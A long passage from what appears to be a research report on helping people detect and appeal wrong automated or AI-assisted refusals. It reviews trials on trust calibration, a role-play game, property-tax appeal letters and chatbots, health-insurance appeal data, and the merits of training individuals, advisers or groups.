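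They had learned how often to believe the model overall, but the experiment found no sign that they also picked up subtle cues to whether a particular answer was true. In the deepfake trial described earlier, practising with right-or-wrong feedback but no explanation produced no measurable gain. Together, these results suggest that trainers should explain after each practice case where the mistake was and how the learner could have found it, though neither trial tested explained feedback on refusals.

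Outside the classroom, people hardly ever find out whether they were right to doubt an AI. The researchers who ran the advice experiment point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't know, and that the truth about financial or career advice may emerge only much later. Practice therefore has to use invented or closed cases with known answers.

If people adjust their trust to the accuracy they see during training, a course in which half of the refusal letters are wrong may teach them to expect half of all refusals to be wrong. No trial described here tested this with refusal letters, but trainers can guard against it by saying that the mix of cases is artificial and including plenty of correct refusals.

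### Playing the part of the AI

Some trainers prefer to let people experience how an AI learns to produce its output. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a game in which the player takes the role of a language model in training. She first guesses the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally picks whichever of two answers a scoring system rates higher. She also writes persuasive messages about losing weight and sees how a model can use emotional appeals.

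The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the game or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then met one of three AI agents: one that asked for a charity donation, one that tried to get money by any means, or a hotel booking assistant that pushed certain hotels.

| Outcome | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy afterwards (ten items, maximum 70) | 55.2 | 51.4 |
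| Trust in AI before and after (1 to 7) | 5.13 to 4.70 | 4.91 to 4.54 |
| Odds of being persuaded, relative to the video group | 0.58 | 1 |

The players' odds of giving in were 42% lower than the video group's. If half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the players would have. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in odds could be anywhere from 1% to 66%. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the game's effect on persuasion probably didn't come from lower trust.

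The study counted resisting either the swindler or the charity as a success, so its main result can't show whether players learned to tell them apart. The amounts people paid suggest that they might have. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than the video group did (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). But these subgroups were small, and participants selected themselves into them by paying.

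The idea behind such games is known as inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. It holds that seeing a weakened form of a misleading argument, together with its rebuttal, makes people more resistant to the full-strength version. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies the theory to AI. He argues that a student who has been fooled by a chatbot is better protected than one who has only heard that chatbots make things up, and he cites 90-second YouTube videos that improved people's ability to spot manipulation. He concedes that nobody has rigorously tested the theory on AI errors.

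Puppart and Aru point to earlier research in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes went on to avoid it even when it was right. After their own lesson, which included screenshots of ChatGPT's failures, learners rejected good advice more often. An inoculation exercise for people who have been refused should therefore include a convincing but wrong decision letter and an equally convincing correct one, and let learners find the difference.

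### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People in the tissue experiment judged well alone but badly when they saw wrong advice, so a natural remedy is to have them judge first. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this among the established strategies against over-reliance. The best-known trial is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who compared three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, one of which was to decide before seeing it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

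A trainer who introduces such a rule should expect complaints and not use satisfaction scores to decide whether to keep it. The unequal benefit is a bigger worry, because trainers can't limit a course for affected people to those who like hard thinking.

The method needs adapting because a refused person can't decide her own loan application before the bank does, and she knows the result by the time she opens the letter. Before she reads the organisation's reasons, she can list her income, debts, addresses, dates of employment and missed payments from her own documents, then compare her list with the reasons. If she reads the reasons first, "irregular income" may start to sound like a fair description of two late payslips. This adaptation is an inference, but it fits the exam study's finding that people judged answers well when they already knew the solution.

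### Does knowing statistics help?

Trainers sometimes suggest teaching the statistics behind AI. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries, who took a 14-question statistics test and read twelve short scenarios. Half of the scenarios had low stakes, such as an app that recommends restaurants. The others had high stakes, such as software that selects CVs, supports court decisions or decides who gets medical care first.

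People who scored higher on the test trusted algorithms less than low scorers did when the stakes were high, and more when the stakes were low. When the scenario described the algorithm's method, a perfect score was associated with trust about 0.6 points lower than a score of zero in high-stakes cases, on a 0-to-5 scale, and about 0.6 points higher in low-stakes ones. The description made little difference to trust. People more familiar with algorithms trusted them much more, by roughly half a point for each point on a 0-to-5 familiarity scale.

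This correlation doesn't show that a statistics lesson would lower anybody's trust. The researchers recruited through social media, and the average participant was 26. In the hiring scenario in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, participants played employers choosing whom to interview, not applicants. They didn't have to tell wrong decisions from right ones, so the study can't show whether the people who were good at statistics were doubting the right algorithms.

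Statistics probably helps people most with one narrow task, understanding why an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Advisers need to understand this, but it is less clear that every client does.

### How quickly the effects fade

Most of these trials tested people within minutes. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes right after the conversation, and the LLMimic players met the persuasive agent in the same session as the game. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, and they explicitly do not claim lasting learning. The best guide to longer delays is the deepfake trial, whose largest gain was no longer statistically significant after two weeks.

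The effect of a warning may weaken even within one sitting. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the groups with AI advice made more errors on the misleading pictures in the second half of the AI phase than in the first, including the group that had read the warning. But in their first experiment, the error rate stayed about the same among students who knew that 20% of the advice was wrong.

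These results are too limited to show how often people need a refresher. But a refusal may arrive months after a course, when the warning may no longer work. It makes more sense to put the warning where people will see it when they need it, for instance on a card they keep with their documents or in the first two minutes of an appointment with an adviser.

### A two-hour session

The plan below is for a group of people who have received refusals or expect to. The last column shows what a trial supports and what is inferred. Even the supported steps come from trials of other tasks, so the plan needs testing before anyone relies on it.

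| Minutes | Activity | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Say that a polished refusal can be wrong, that many refusals are right, and that the way to tell is to check. | Trials support short warnings, with mixed results against wrong advice. The second and third parts of the message are inference. |
| 5–20 | Each learner fills in a sheet of her own facts before seeing any letter. | Inference from trials in which people judged before seeing the AI's answer. |
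| 20–40 | The trainer works through two letters, one right and one wrong, and marks where errors usually sit. | The deepfake trial supports tips with examples. Using them on letters is inference. |
| 40–85 | Learners judge eight practice letters, choosing to accept, ask or challenge, and hear after each one what the answer was and why. | Trials support feedback for adjusting overall trust. Expecting it to sharpen judgement when explained is inference. |
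| 85–110 | Each learner writes the question or the ground for one letter. | The French workshop supports practising follow-up questions. Applying this to refusals is inference. |
| 110–120 | Learners take home the fact sheet and a card with the warning and the checks. | Inference from the fading of the deepfake lesson. |

The three choices adapt an exercise that Komissarov uses in his courses, where learners decide whether to accept an AI's output, verify it or pass it to a human expert. "Ask" lets people act on a doubt that they can't yet support. Each choice should be correct for at least one practice letter, as it is in these invented ones.

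| Refusal | Learner's documents | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit: savings of €12,400, limit €10,000 | Bank statements show €2,400 | Challenge, because the true figure is under the limit |
| Loan: debts of €14,000, limit €12,000 | Statements show €14,000 | Accept, unless there is a reason to dispute the limit |
| Flat: income of €2,100 a month, minimum €2,500 | Payslips show €2,200 | Ask for a correction, but don't appeal on this ground, because the true income is also too low |
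| Job: "other candidates matched our profile better" | A CV | Ask what data and scores the employer used |

The flat letter is the hardest and probably the most useful. It separates learners who challenge any mistake from those who also ask whether the mistake changed the result. The trainer should count each learner's challenges to wrong refusals separately from their challenges to correct ones.

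The plan leaves out the lecture on how AI works. The longer text in Estonia raised students' opinion of their own knowledge but had no detectable effect on their resistance to wrong advice. The workshop in France mixed such teaching with practice, so its results can't show what the explanation contributed. A role-play like LLMimic is worth the time if the group also deals with chatbots that sell or persuade, the situation its trial tested. Someone holding a refusal letter would probably gain more from spending that half hour working through four more letters.

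## Helping people to file an appeal

A person who has found a mistake in a refusal she received must still find the right office, fill in an appeal form, attach proof and send everything before the deadline. Filing frictions are the time, paperwork, missing information and worry that stop people from doing this. The strongest evidence on how to reduce them comes from property tax appeals in the United States.

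### A formula that owners can challenge

American counties tax a home on its estimated market value. Few homes sell in any one year, so a county uses a formula to value the rest, and owners who disagree can appeal. Public records show who appealed and who won, so researchers can help a randomly chosen group of owners and track whether they appeal and win. Researchers can rarely do this with loan or hiring decisions.

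In Dallas County, Texas, appraisers sort houses into more than 4,800 neighbourhoods and 28 building classes, according to the Dallas Central Appraisal District's *Valuation Processes*. They build one model for each class within a neighbourhood. Each model starts from the cost of rebuilding the house, subtracts depreciation, adds the value of the land and adjusts the total to match recent local sales. Appraisers don't usually look inside. The district's *2025 Mass Appraisal Report* says they assume the interior is in similar condition to the exterior unless they have information to the contrary. An owner may therefore know about a problem that the valuation doesn't account for, such as a rotten kitchen floor, and the same report calls owners one of the best sources for finding incorrect data.

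These models are statistical but not necessarily AI, and the appeals differ from most challenges to AI decisions in other ways. In Dallas, filing is free and cannot raise the tax. Property owners who appealed without an agent in 2020 won about 70% of the time. A rejected job applicant doesn't have odds that good or a public list of comparable cases.

Market value is also a matter of judgement. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) reports that most owners who appeal offer a favourable figure, such as the price of a neighbour's house, rather than correct an obvious error. Some appeal even though their valuation is already below an independent estimate. A successful appeal therefore doesn't prove that the valuation was wrong. These trials measure whether people file and sometimes whether they win, but not whether they can tell a wrong decision from a right one.

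### A letter with a ready-made argument

In May 2020, Nathan and colleagues sent letters to 50,394 households chosen at random from 78,462 in Dallas. Every letter led to a website with step-by-step instructions for filing an appeal online or by post. Some letters also contained an argument written for that household. An algorithm had found a similar house nearby that had recently sold for 5% to 20% less than the county's valuation of the recipient's home. The letter showed the argument as it would look on the form, with the right box ticked, the sale price entered and a short note giving the other house's address and date of sale. The letter also said that an owner might not need a hearing and would face no penalty for missing one.

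Among households that received no letter, 8.67% appealed. A letter with only the guide raised that share by 1.79 percentage points, and one with both the guide and the argument raised it by 3.51. Using national postal statistics, Nathan and colleagues estimated that about 70% of recipients read their letters, which puts the effect of the fuller letter on its readers at 4.98 points. The 3.51-point figure is more useful for planning a mailing because it includes people who don't read the letter.

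Every 1,000 of the fuller letters led to about 35 more appeals and 26 more wins. Owners won 75% of these extra appeals, close to the 78% success rate in the group without a letter. However, the researchers had supplied the argument, and it suited the reviewers, because the district itself typically compares recent sales when it discusses an appeal with an owner.

Many people used the information they received. Among owners who appealed online, 3.4% of those without a letter happened to enter almost exactly the value that the researchers would have suggested. The fuller letter raised that share by about 15 percentage points. One recipient wrote, "In the past, I have not had this information."

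The evidence suggests that the letter did more than remind owners. A reminder should have worked equally well with or without the argument, but adding the argument doubled the effect. Owners who had just received an official notice from the county also responded to the basic letter about as much as those who had not (1.4 points against 1.9, a difference that chance could explain). Even with the best letter, about 88% of households did not file an appeal themselves.

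### What filing costs people

Nathan and colleagues put a price on the frictions by using a quirk of Texas law. The taxable value of a main home can rise by at most 10% a year. If A is the county's valuation, Ā the cap and τ the tax rate, the owner pays

tax = τ × min(A, Ā).

Suppose the county values a house at $330,000, the cap is $310,000 and the tax rate is 2%. An owner who gets the valuation cut to $315,000 wins her appeal but saves nothing, because she was already taxed on only $310,000. If she gets it cut to $300,000, she saves $200.

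Owners just above the cap thus had less to gain from appealing than owners just below it. For every $10,000 by which a valuation exceeded the cap, the tax at stake fell by $209 and the share of owners appealing fell by about 4.5 points, or 2.14 points for every $100 of tax at stake. Homes to which the cap did not apply showed no such drop, so the smaller gain probably caused it. The fuller letter raised filing among its readers by 4.98 points, the same effect as raising the likely gain by about $232.

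Nathan and colleagues treat $232 as a minimum, because readers still had to file the form and deal with the reply. The figure is rough because it assumes that owners consider only this year's tax, and that people who respond to a letter resemble those who respond to money. A local firm charges a comparable flat fee for handling an appeal, $139 or $305 for most homes.

Owners who appealed in 2020 saved $338 on average, counting those who lost. A free appeal with good odds was only modestly worth the trouble. People who don't appeal may have judged this correctly, so a helper can often achieve more by doing some of the work for them than by urging them to appeal.

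### Adding a chatbot

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI chatbot helps people file an appeal. The study recruited 645 Dallas households and gave them all a website with details of their own home, filing instructions and evidence for an appeal. For a random half, the site also had a chatbot that answered questions about their case, and 78% of these households started a conversation with it. Of the households with the chatbot, 50.5% filed without a human agent, compared with 41.4% of the others.

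Conversation transcripts and click records suggest that the chatbot helped owners judge the information they had and act on it. Owners with the chatbot spent 17.3 minutes on the site, compared with 12.1 for the others, and uploaded their own evidence more often, according to a summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* that advocates of taxing land value published on progress.org.

That summary describes the chatbot's effect as nearly double the letter's, but the two trials started from very different filing rates. The table compares them by the odds of filing, which are the share of people who filed divided by the share who did not. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the odds with help divided by the odds without it.

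| Help | Compared with | Filed without it | Filed with it | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with a guide | No letter | 8.7% | 10.5% | 1.23 |
| Letter with a guide and an argument | No letter | 8.7% | 12.2% | 1.46 |
| Chatbot | The same website without a chatbot | 41.4% | 50.5% | 1.44 |

By this measure, the fuller letter and the chatbot did about equally well. Improving on the comparison group was harder in the chatbot trial, because that group already had instructions and evidence. But the chatbot's users were unusually keen. The trial's registration, Holz's *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (2026), describes sending postcards to 45,200 households, about 70 for each household that took part. People who walk into an advice centre are probably more like these volunteers than like the average householder.

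The 9.1-point gain is in filing appeals, and the registration lists winning them as a secondary outcome. The gain was smaller among owners with less education, owners with cheaper homes and owners from racial or ethnic minorities, though the estimates for each group are imprecise. One possible reason is that a chatbot helps most when its user knows what to ask. People don't need to ask anything to use a printed argument, so an agency might give everyone the argument first and offer the chatbot as an extra.

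### What makes people decide to file

Campaigners often try to encourage people by telling them how many others have acted. Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) tested this approach in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, an experiment with 3,681 Dallas homeowners who answered a survey in 2022. The survey randomly showed each owner all, some or none of three accurate figures: the average saving from an appeal, the share of owners of similar homes who appealed, and the share of the richest 1% who did. Most owners had been wrong about all three.

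Each extra $100 that people expected to save made them 1.3 percentage points more likely to appeal, from a baseline of 45.5%. Learning how many similar owners appealed made no detectable difference. Learning about the rich made people feel that the system was less fair but did not make them file. The researchers asked 84 experts to predict the results, and about three quarters expected the behaviour of similar owners to matter.

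A leaflet that opens with "thousands have already appealed" will therefore probably persuade fewer people to appeal than one that gives an honest figure for the likely gain. This may not hold for every kind of decision. Most people find property-tax appeals acceptable, but someone accused of benefit fraud may be ashamed to object, and knowing that others have done so might help her.

*Paying Your Fair Share* (2024), by Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, found that homeowners who came to believe that others paid a higher tax rate were less likely to appeal their property taxes. But comparing a tax rate with the county's average doesn't show whether the county has valued a particular house correctly. So a trainer who relies on people's sense of unfairness may increase the number of appeals without improving their quality.

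### When more appeals don't bring more wins

The trial in Indianapolis gives less reason for optimism than the one in Dallas. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, studied owners whose homes the county values with a proprietary formula. A control group received no help. The others received one of three packages:

- information about the average gain from appealing;
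- the information and a step-by-step guide;
- the information, the guide and a form of insurance, which paid owners who appealed and got a tax cut of less than $75.

Black and Hispanic owners without help were more likely than other owners to want to appeal, but slightly less likely to do it. Only 40% of them had known they could appeal, compared with 64% of other owners. Information about the average gain did not make them more likely to file, but they were 14.4 percentage points more likely to file with insurance than with the guide alone. Other owners responded to the information but not to the insurance.

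Holz and colleagues infer that minority owners expected the county to treat them worse than average, so the average gain meant little to them. The insurance, however, paid out whatever the county did. An advice agency could apply the same principle by covering costs such as postage or copying, or by promising to handle the correspondence.

The three packages greatly increased filing among both minority and non-minority owners, but only non-minority owners won significantly more reductions. Likewise, men won significantly more reductions and women did not. A significant result in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, but a second experiment also suggests a difference. The researchers asked county assessors for help with an appeal. Assessors answered minority owners less often than others, even when the owner mentioned evidence such as a recent appraisal. They also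 answered women less often, and mentioning evidence closed about 70% of that gap.

Observational records from Cook County, Illinois, show a similar pattern. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-Leon and Howard, 2021) found that minority owners there appealed less often, won less often when they did, and usually got smaller reductions when they won. They gained less from the right to appeal even though minority owners had better grounds for using it. In the paper's wider data, their homes were assessed 5% to 6% higher relative to market price than those of their non-minority neighbours.

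Helping the wrong people appeal can harm others when everyone shares a fixed bill. In Cook County, appeals moved about $2 billion of property tax from businesses to homeowners between 2021 and 2023, according to WTTW News' *Appeals Filed by Cook County Businesses Added $2B to Homeowners’ Property Tax Bills*. Appeals can also harm others when applicants compete for a few subsidised flats. Anyone running a filing programme should therefore record who wins as well as who files.

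### Appeals against health insurers

Health insurance has no comparable trial, but there are good figures on how often people appeal, though these don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health-policy foundation, surveyed 4,589 adults with private insurance in 2025. In its report, *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (2026), 21% said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. About half of those had challenged the refusal. Many of the others thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact.

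People who challenged a refusal had mixed results. When the insurer had refused care in advance, 30% got it approved, a quarter got approval for something different and a third got nothing. When it had refused to pay for care already given, a third got their bill reduced or cancelled. Most people who got a decision on such a bill had waited a month or more. One man, Oscar, simply paid for his laboratory tests because he was afraid an unpaid bill might hurt his credit record.

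The appeal rate is far lower in insurers' own records. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy on the federal insurance website. KFF counted about 85 million refused claims from doctors and hospitals in the insurers' networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about three in a thousand.

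The two sources count different things. The survey asked people about refusals they remembered, and "challenge" could include a phone call. KFF counted formal appeals against all refused claims, many of which were refused for administrative reasons such as duplicate bills, missing information or late paperwork. Course designers who promise to raise "the appeal rate" should specify which rate they mean.

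Success rates vary with the type of insurance. "Prior authorisation" means the insurer must approve care before the patient receives it. The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) and cover the largest insurers.

| Type of refusal | Year | Appeals that reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for care already given, federal marketplace plans | 2024 | About 34% |
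| Prior authorisation, federal marketplace plans | 2025 | 43% |
| Prior authorisation, Medicaid managed care (low incomes or disabilities) | 2025 | 47% |
| Prior authorisation, Medicare Advantage (private plans, mainly for people over 65) | 2025 | 67% |

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals that year, and that insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed. The 80.7% covers all insurers and includes partial reversals, so it is not evidence that appeals succeeded less often in 2025. In marketplace plans, the share of appeals that reversed a refusal to pay fell from 44% in 2023, by KFF's earlier count, to 34% in 2024.

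A reversal rate of 67% does not prove that two thirds of all refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases, or with a doctor willing to write for them, are more likely to appeal. Some insurers may also reverse a refusal because the appeal supplied a document missing from the first request. In Dallas, a randomized trial found that additional appeals succeeded almost as often as the usual ones. Without a similar trial in health insurance, nobody can say whether the same would happen there.

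Training should teach people to find out why a claim was refused before they write an appeal, because the right response depends on the reason. In the marketplace data, only 5% of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative and 36% were "other". A patient whose claim lacked a code needs her doctor's office to send a corrected claim, and a letter about her illness will not help.

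### AI tools that draft appeals

Many people now use AI to write their appeals. In a survey cited in progress.org's summary of the chatbot trial, 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent had used a general tool such as ChatGPT. Journalists also recommend AI for appealing medical refusals, as Semuels (2026) does in TIME's *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*. KFF expects AI to help patients and doctors appeal, but warns that federal oversight to protect consumers may be hard to achieve.

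The chatbot trial is the best independent evidence on such tools, but it concerned property tax and did not measure how much AI improves a patient's or a job applicant's chances. If some owners in the comparison group used ChatGPT on their own, the 9.1-point difference may understate how much an AI tool helps people who would otherwise have none.

Companies that sell help with appeals report much bigger numbers. Ownwell uses AI to prepare property-tax appeals and charges a quarter of the savings. The website aihomebuilding.pages.dev repeats its claim that 86% of its appeals succeed and save customers $774 a year on average. Ownwell's success rate has no comparison group, and 78% of the Dallas owners who received no letter and filed without an agent won in 2020, though the two rates come from different places and years.

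A firm can raise its success rate by choosing its customers, even if its software doesn't help them. In an invented example, 600 owners have strong cases and win 90% of the time unaided, and 400 have weak cases and win 30% of the time, so 66% win overall. A firm that accepts only the strong cases can truthfully advertise a 90% success rate without improving anyone's chances. Before recommending a paid tool, an adviser should ask how many cases the firm turned away, whether "success" means a lower valuation or a lower bill, and how similar people did on their own.

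A tool can also leave out the fact that determines whether an appeal is worthwhile. *Why I Walked Away From the Dallas Morning News' New Property Tax Service* describes a $69 report whose sign-up pages mentioned neither the Texas cap nor the frozen taxes of owners over 65. Some customers would have paid for an appeal that could save them nothing. The author launched a rival product, so the criticism isn't neutral, but the arithmetic of the cap supports it.

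General-purpose chatbots can also invent a rule, a quotation or a detail about the person appealing. She should give the chatbot her documents, ask for a draft of no more than a page, and check every name, date, amount and legal reference against the originals before she signs.

### What to give people

These trials support telling people what they are likely to gain from an appeal, what steps to take, which argument fits their case, and when the deadline is, though each kind of help can go wrong.

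An honest estimate of the gain combines the chance of winning with what a win is worth. In the model that Holz and colleagues use for Indianapolis, a person files if

p × g > c,

where p is the chance she sees of winning, g the gain if she wins and c the cost of filing, including the hassle. For Dallas owners, 0.697 × $485 comes to $338. For a medical bill of $1,000 that the insurer might cancel, a 34% chance gives $340. An average can mislead in both directions. It gave false hope to Dallas owners far above the cap, and it left minority owners in Indianapolis unmoved. An adviser who has no reliable figures, as with most job refusals, should say so and describe what a win would change.

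Instructions work best when they follow the actual form, screen by screen. Dallas published instructions, but in a long document that was hard to find, and some commercial websites made the process look harder than it was. Steps go out of date, so each set of instructions needs a date and a person responsible for checking it. Instructions should also say who holds the evidence. In the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, patients often didn't know whether to go to the insurer or to their doctor. One couple won partial payment for genetic testing only after the oncologist sent more information.

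The argument had about as much effect in Dallas as the guide, and it is the hardest part to supply. Nathan and colleagues could produce thousands of arguments because sale prices are public. Their algorithm looked only for houses that had sold for less, which is fair in advocacy but a poor way to find out whether a valuation is wrong. If an agency likewise looked only for evidence against refusals, it would produce plausible objections to correct decisions. The agency should start from a fact that the person has checked and can prove.

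The draft below is written for the invented tenant whose file contained someone else's eviction, and it follows the pattern of the Dallas letter. The tenant states one fact, attaches the proof and asks for a specific action. No trial has tested this draft.

> I am appealing against your refusal of [date], reference [number]. Your file lists an eviction from [address] in [year]. I have never lived there. I attach my tenancy agreements for that period and a copy of my identity card. Please remove the entry, reassess my application using the corrected record, and send me both results. If I meet your requirements, please offer me this flat or the next similar one. I asked for my data on [date] and may add further grounds when I receive it.

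A ready-made appeal can tempt people to sign something that isn't true of them, so the adviser should leave the decisive fact blank and have the person fill it in from her own documents.

Help has to reach people while they can still use it. Dallas owners have about a month to appeal, and the 2020 letters reached most of them with more than three weeks left. In 2026 the postcards were due to arrive about halfway through the period, when many owners had probably already filed. People are refused loans, jobs and benefits on different days, so a course or a mass mailing will miss most of them. An agency can instead ask organisations to print its telephone number on their refusal letters, and keep a few appointments free each week for people close to their deadline. Stating the deadline without offering other help is probably not enough, since the evidence from Dallas suggests that reminders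 did little. It can also push people into sending a weak appeal in a hurry, unless they know that they can add further grounds later.

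## Whether to train individuals, advisers or groups

A programme can train people who may receive a refusal, the advisers they turn to, or groups of people assessed by the same system. Affected people know their own circumstances. Advisers, such as social counsellors, legal aid workers and union representatives, see many refusals. Groups can compare cases and notice that a system makes the same mistake repeatedly. No trial seems to have trained all three and compared how many wrong decisions each got corrected. The evidence comes from interviews, one small comparison of people working alone and together, and a few campaigns with documented results.

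### Individuals know the facts but rarely practise

Affected people often know the facts that would expose a mistake, but they may go years without a refusal involving AI and then face one while worried about rent.

Training advisers can take much less time per refusal than training individuals. In an invented example, a charity gives 1,000 residents a two-hour course, and 50 of them receive a refusal involving AI within a year. That is 2,000 hours of training, or 40 hours per refusal, and many will have forgotten the course by then. If the charity instead gives ten advisers a 20-hour course, and each then handles 60 refusals a year, the training takes 200 hours for 600 refusals, or 20 minutes each. But advisers help only the people who reach them, so if one refused resident in ten seeks advice, training the advisers does nothing for 45 of the 50.

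For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 21 people in six countries, all of whom had rented out their homes for short stays, how they would contest a decision. Each read a fictional letter in which the city said it had found their home illegally rented to tourists, threatened a penalty of up to €21,750, and mentioned that it used an AI system in its investigations. The researchers based the case on a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had designed but not yet used as of January 2024.

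All the participants first wanted to know why the city suspected them. The explanation they received listed factors and weights, such as +3.87 for the street and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. It gave them nothing they could respond to, and one said, "Don't give me these numbers." Most planned to accept the warning if they had broken the rules, or to show their licence if they had one. Some questioned the system itself only when they imagined that they had never let the home, because it is hard to prove that something did not happen.

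The researchers chose seven people with little knowledge of AI, seven with some and seven with a lot. Those with little knowledge mostly didn't care how the system worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information. Even people with technical backgrounds had doubts. Only those who had worked on AI fairness wanted to challenge things like the choice of factors or how the city developed the model. This is another reason to leave how the model works out of a course for the general public.

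All 21 participants had degrees, and the penalty was imaginary. A few admitted they would not have read the information about the system if the interviewer had not asked them to. People with less education who face a real penalty will probably need more help than this group asked for.

### What stops people from following up

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) covers people with far less money and power. The researchers interviewed Irula villagers near Chennai, India, members of a historically marginalised Indigenous people, who were applying for land deeds. They also interviewed applicants for affordable housing in two cities near Boston, and the charity workers, lawyers and officials involved in both places. The study concerns decisions that people made without algorithms, so its findings apply to AI decisions only by analogy.

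In India, people who followed up an application lost a day's pay, travelled a long way and paid for photocopies. Officials sometimes denied having received the papers, and some demanded bribes. People also feared retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for housing because they had not supported him in an election.

Near Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. One woman had asked about her application regularly for about a decade, until staff told her that her name was no longer on the list and she should reapply. Some immigrants did not want to appeal. The authority denied priority status to a woman from El Salvador, who appealed with a case manager's help and won. She told the researchers that she still didn't understand the refusal and wouldn't appeal again because she did not want to bother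 anybody.

Her adviser secured the right result without teaching her how to do it herself. That is a success if the programme aims to correct wrong decisions, but not if it aims for people to manage the next refusal alone. To achieve the second aim, a course would have had to change how she saw her own right to complain.

### What advisers add

Advisers in both countries had skills that come from handling many cases. Coordinators in India kept dated copies of applications and asked officials to sign them at each visit, so that officials could not later deny receiving them. A case manager near Boston noticed housing staff asking a client for information that state rules did not require. Lawyers knew which legal arguments applied, such as a disabled tenant's right to a reasonable adjustment. One lawyer said that clients who face losing their housing benefit tend to apologise and promise it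 won't happen again. He would instead show that the client was in treatment and that a doctor would review the medication, which addresses the authority's actual concern.

Advisers are useful only if people can find them. The Indian coordinators went door to door, but people near Boston often reached a lawyer through a chain of referrals. Legal services there also focused on keeping people in their homes, and fewer helped with refused applications. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* recommends training more intermediaries and using systems to ask applicants whether they would like an advocate to contact them. Naveena Karusala, one of the researchers, told Harvard's engineering school that intermediaries should also learn how the decision process works.

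*Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) examines what advisers need to challenge an AI decision. The researchers worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. They first studied what the counsellors needed to know, then turned those needs into requirements, and finally built and evaluated rough and then detailed versions of the interface.

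The counsellors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring the system's predictions, which are close to what-if access. They wanted short, simple explanations written with regard for how a client might feel reading them. Explanations helped them find reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with the client, and a conversational format let them ask follow-up questions. Human intervention remained crucial.

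This suggests that a course for advisers should cover the agency's procedure, practice in changing one fact at a time, and how to explain a fraud score to a frightened client. The study is about the design of a tool, so it does not show whether counsellors who use one win more cases.

Advisers can also notice patterns, particularly if they share notes. Suppose that a share p of refusals contains the same error, such as another person's record in the file. The chance that an adviser with n cases meets it at least twice is

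1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If an error appears in 5% of cases, an adviser with 20 cases a year has a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice. Three advisers who pool their 60 cases have an 81% chance. A shared log of refusals that records the organisation's name, the stated reason and the error may therefore help more than another day of training.

Huang and Grote, who also favour caseworkers, concede that this takes more resources and warn against treating explanations as a cheap alternative. Advisers, however, know only what their clients tell them, and an adviser who depends on good relations with an agency may hesitate to press a complaint against it.

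### Reasoning alone and together

Teaching people in groups is cheaper than teaching them one by one, but it may not help them understand a decision. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 people working alone with 31 people in eight groups of three to five. None had technical knowledge of AI. They received up to 36 cards explaining the Austrian employment agency's system for rating jobseekers, which the agency never put into live use. They answered four questions about an invented jobseeker, Harald, including whether he could correct his data and appeal. The table shows the average number of correct answers, calculated here from the individual results.

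| Participants | Number of people | Correct answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 12 | 3.2 |
| All eight groups | 31 | 2.2 |
| The two groups of jobseekers | 8 | 1.5 |
| A group from job training who knew one another | 5 | 4.0 |

People working alone read with more concentration, and several calculated Harald's score exactly, which no group did. But they had 20 minutes for the questions, while the groups had 15, and 11 of the 12 had a university education, compared with about half of the people in groups. Organisations had helped to assemble most of the groups, so people were not randomly assigned to work alone or in a group. The comparison therefore can't show that working in a group made people do worse.

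The differences between groups matter more to a trainer. Members of the best group trusted one another and searched the cards together. The jobseekers, whom the system would have rated, tended to give up. One said, "I'm too stupid for that," and another compared the language on the cards to letters from a court. Affected people who train together evidently also need simpler material and someone who keeps discouraged members involved.

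Groups did help people weigh arguments. Each group also had to decide whether the agency should use the system. In one group, three of the four members supported using it until one of the three studied its weights and objected that it favoured men and counted caring duties against women only. All three changed their minds. But in another group, three retired volunteers who had opposed the system eventually voted for it, partly for the sake of agreement. One of them said, "I say 'yes' but I'm leaning towards 'no'."

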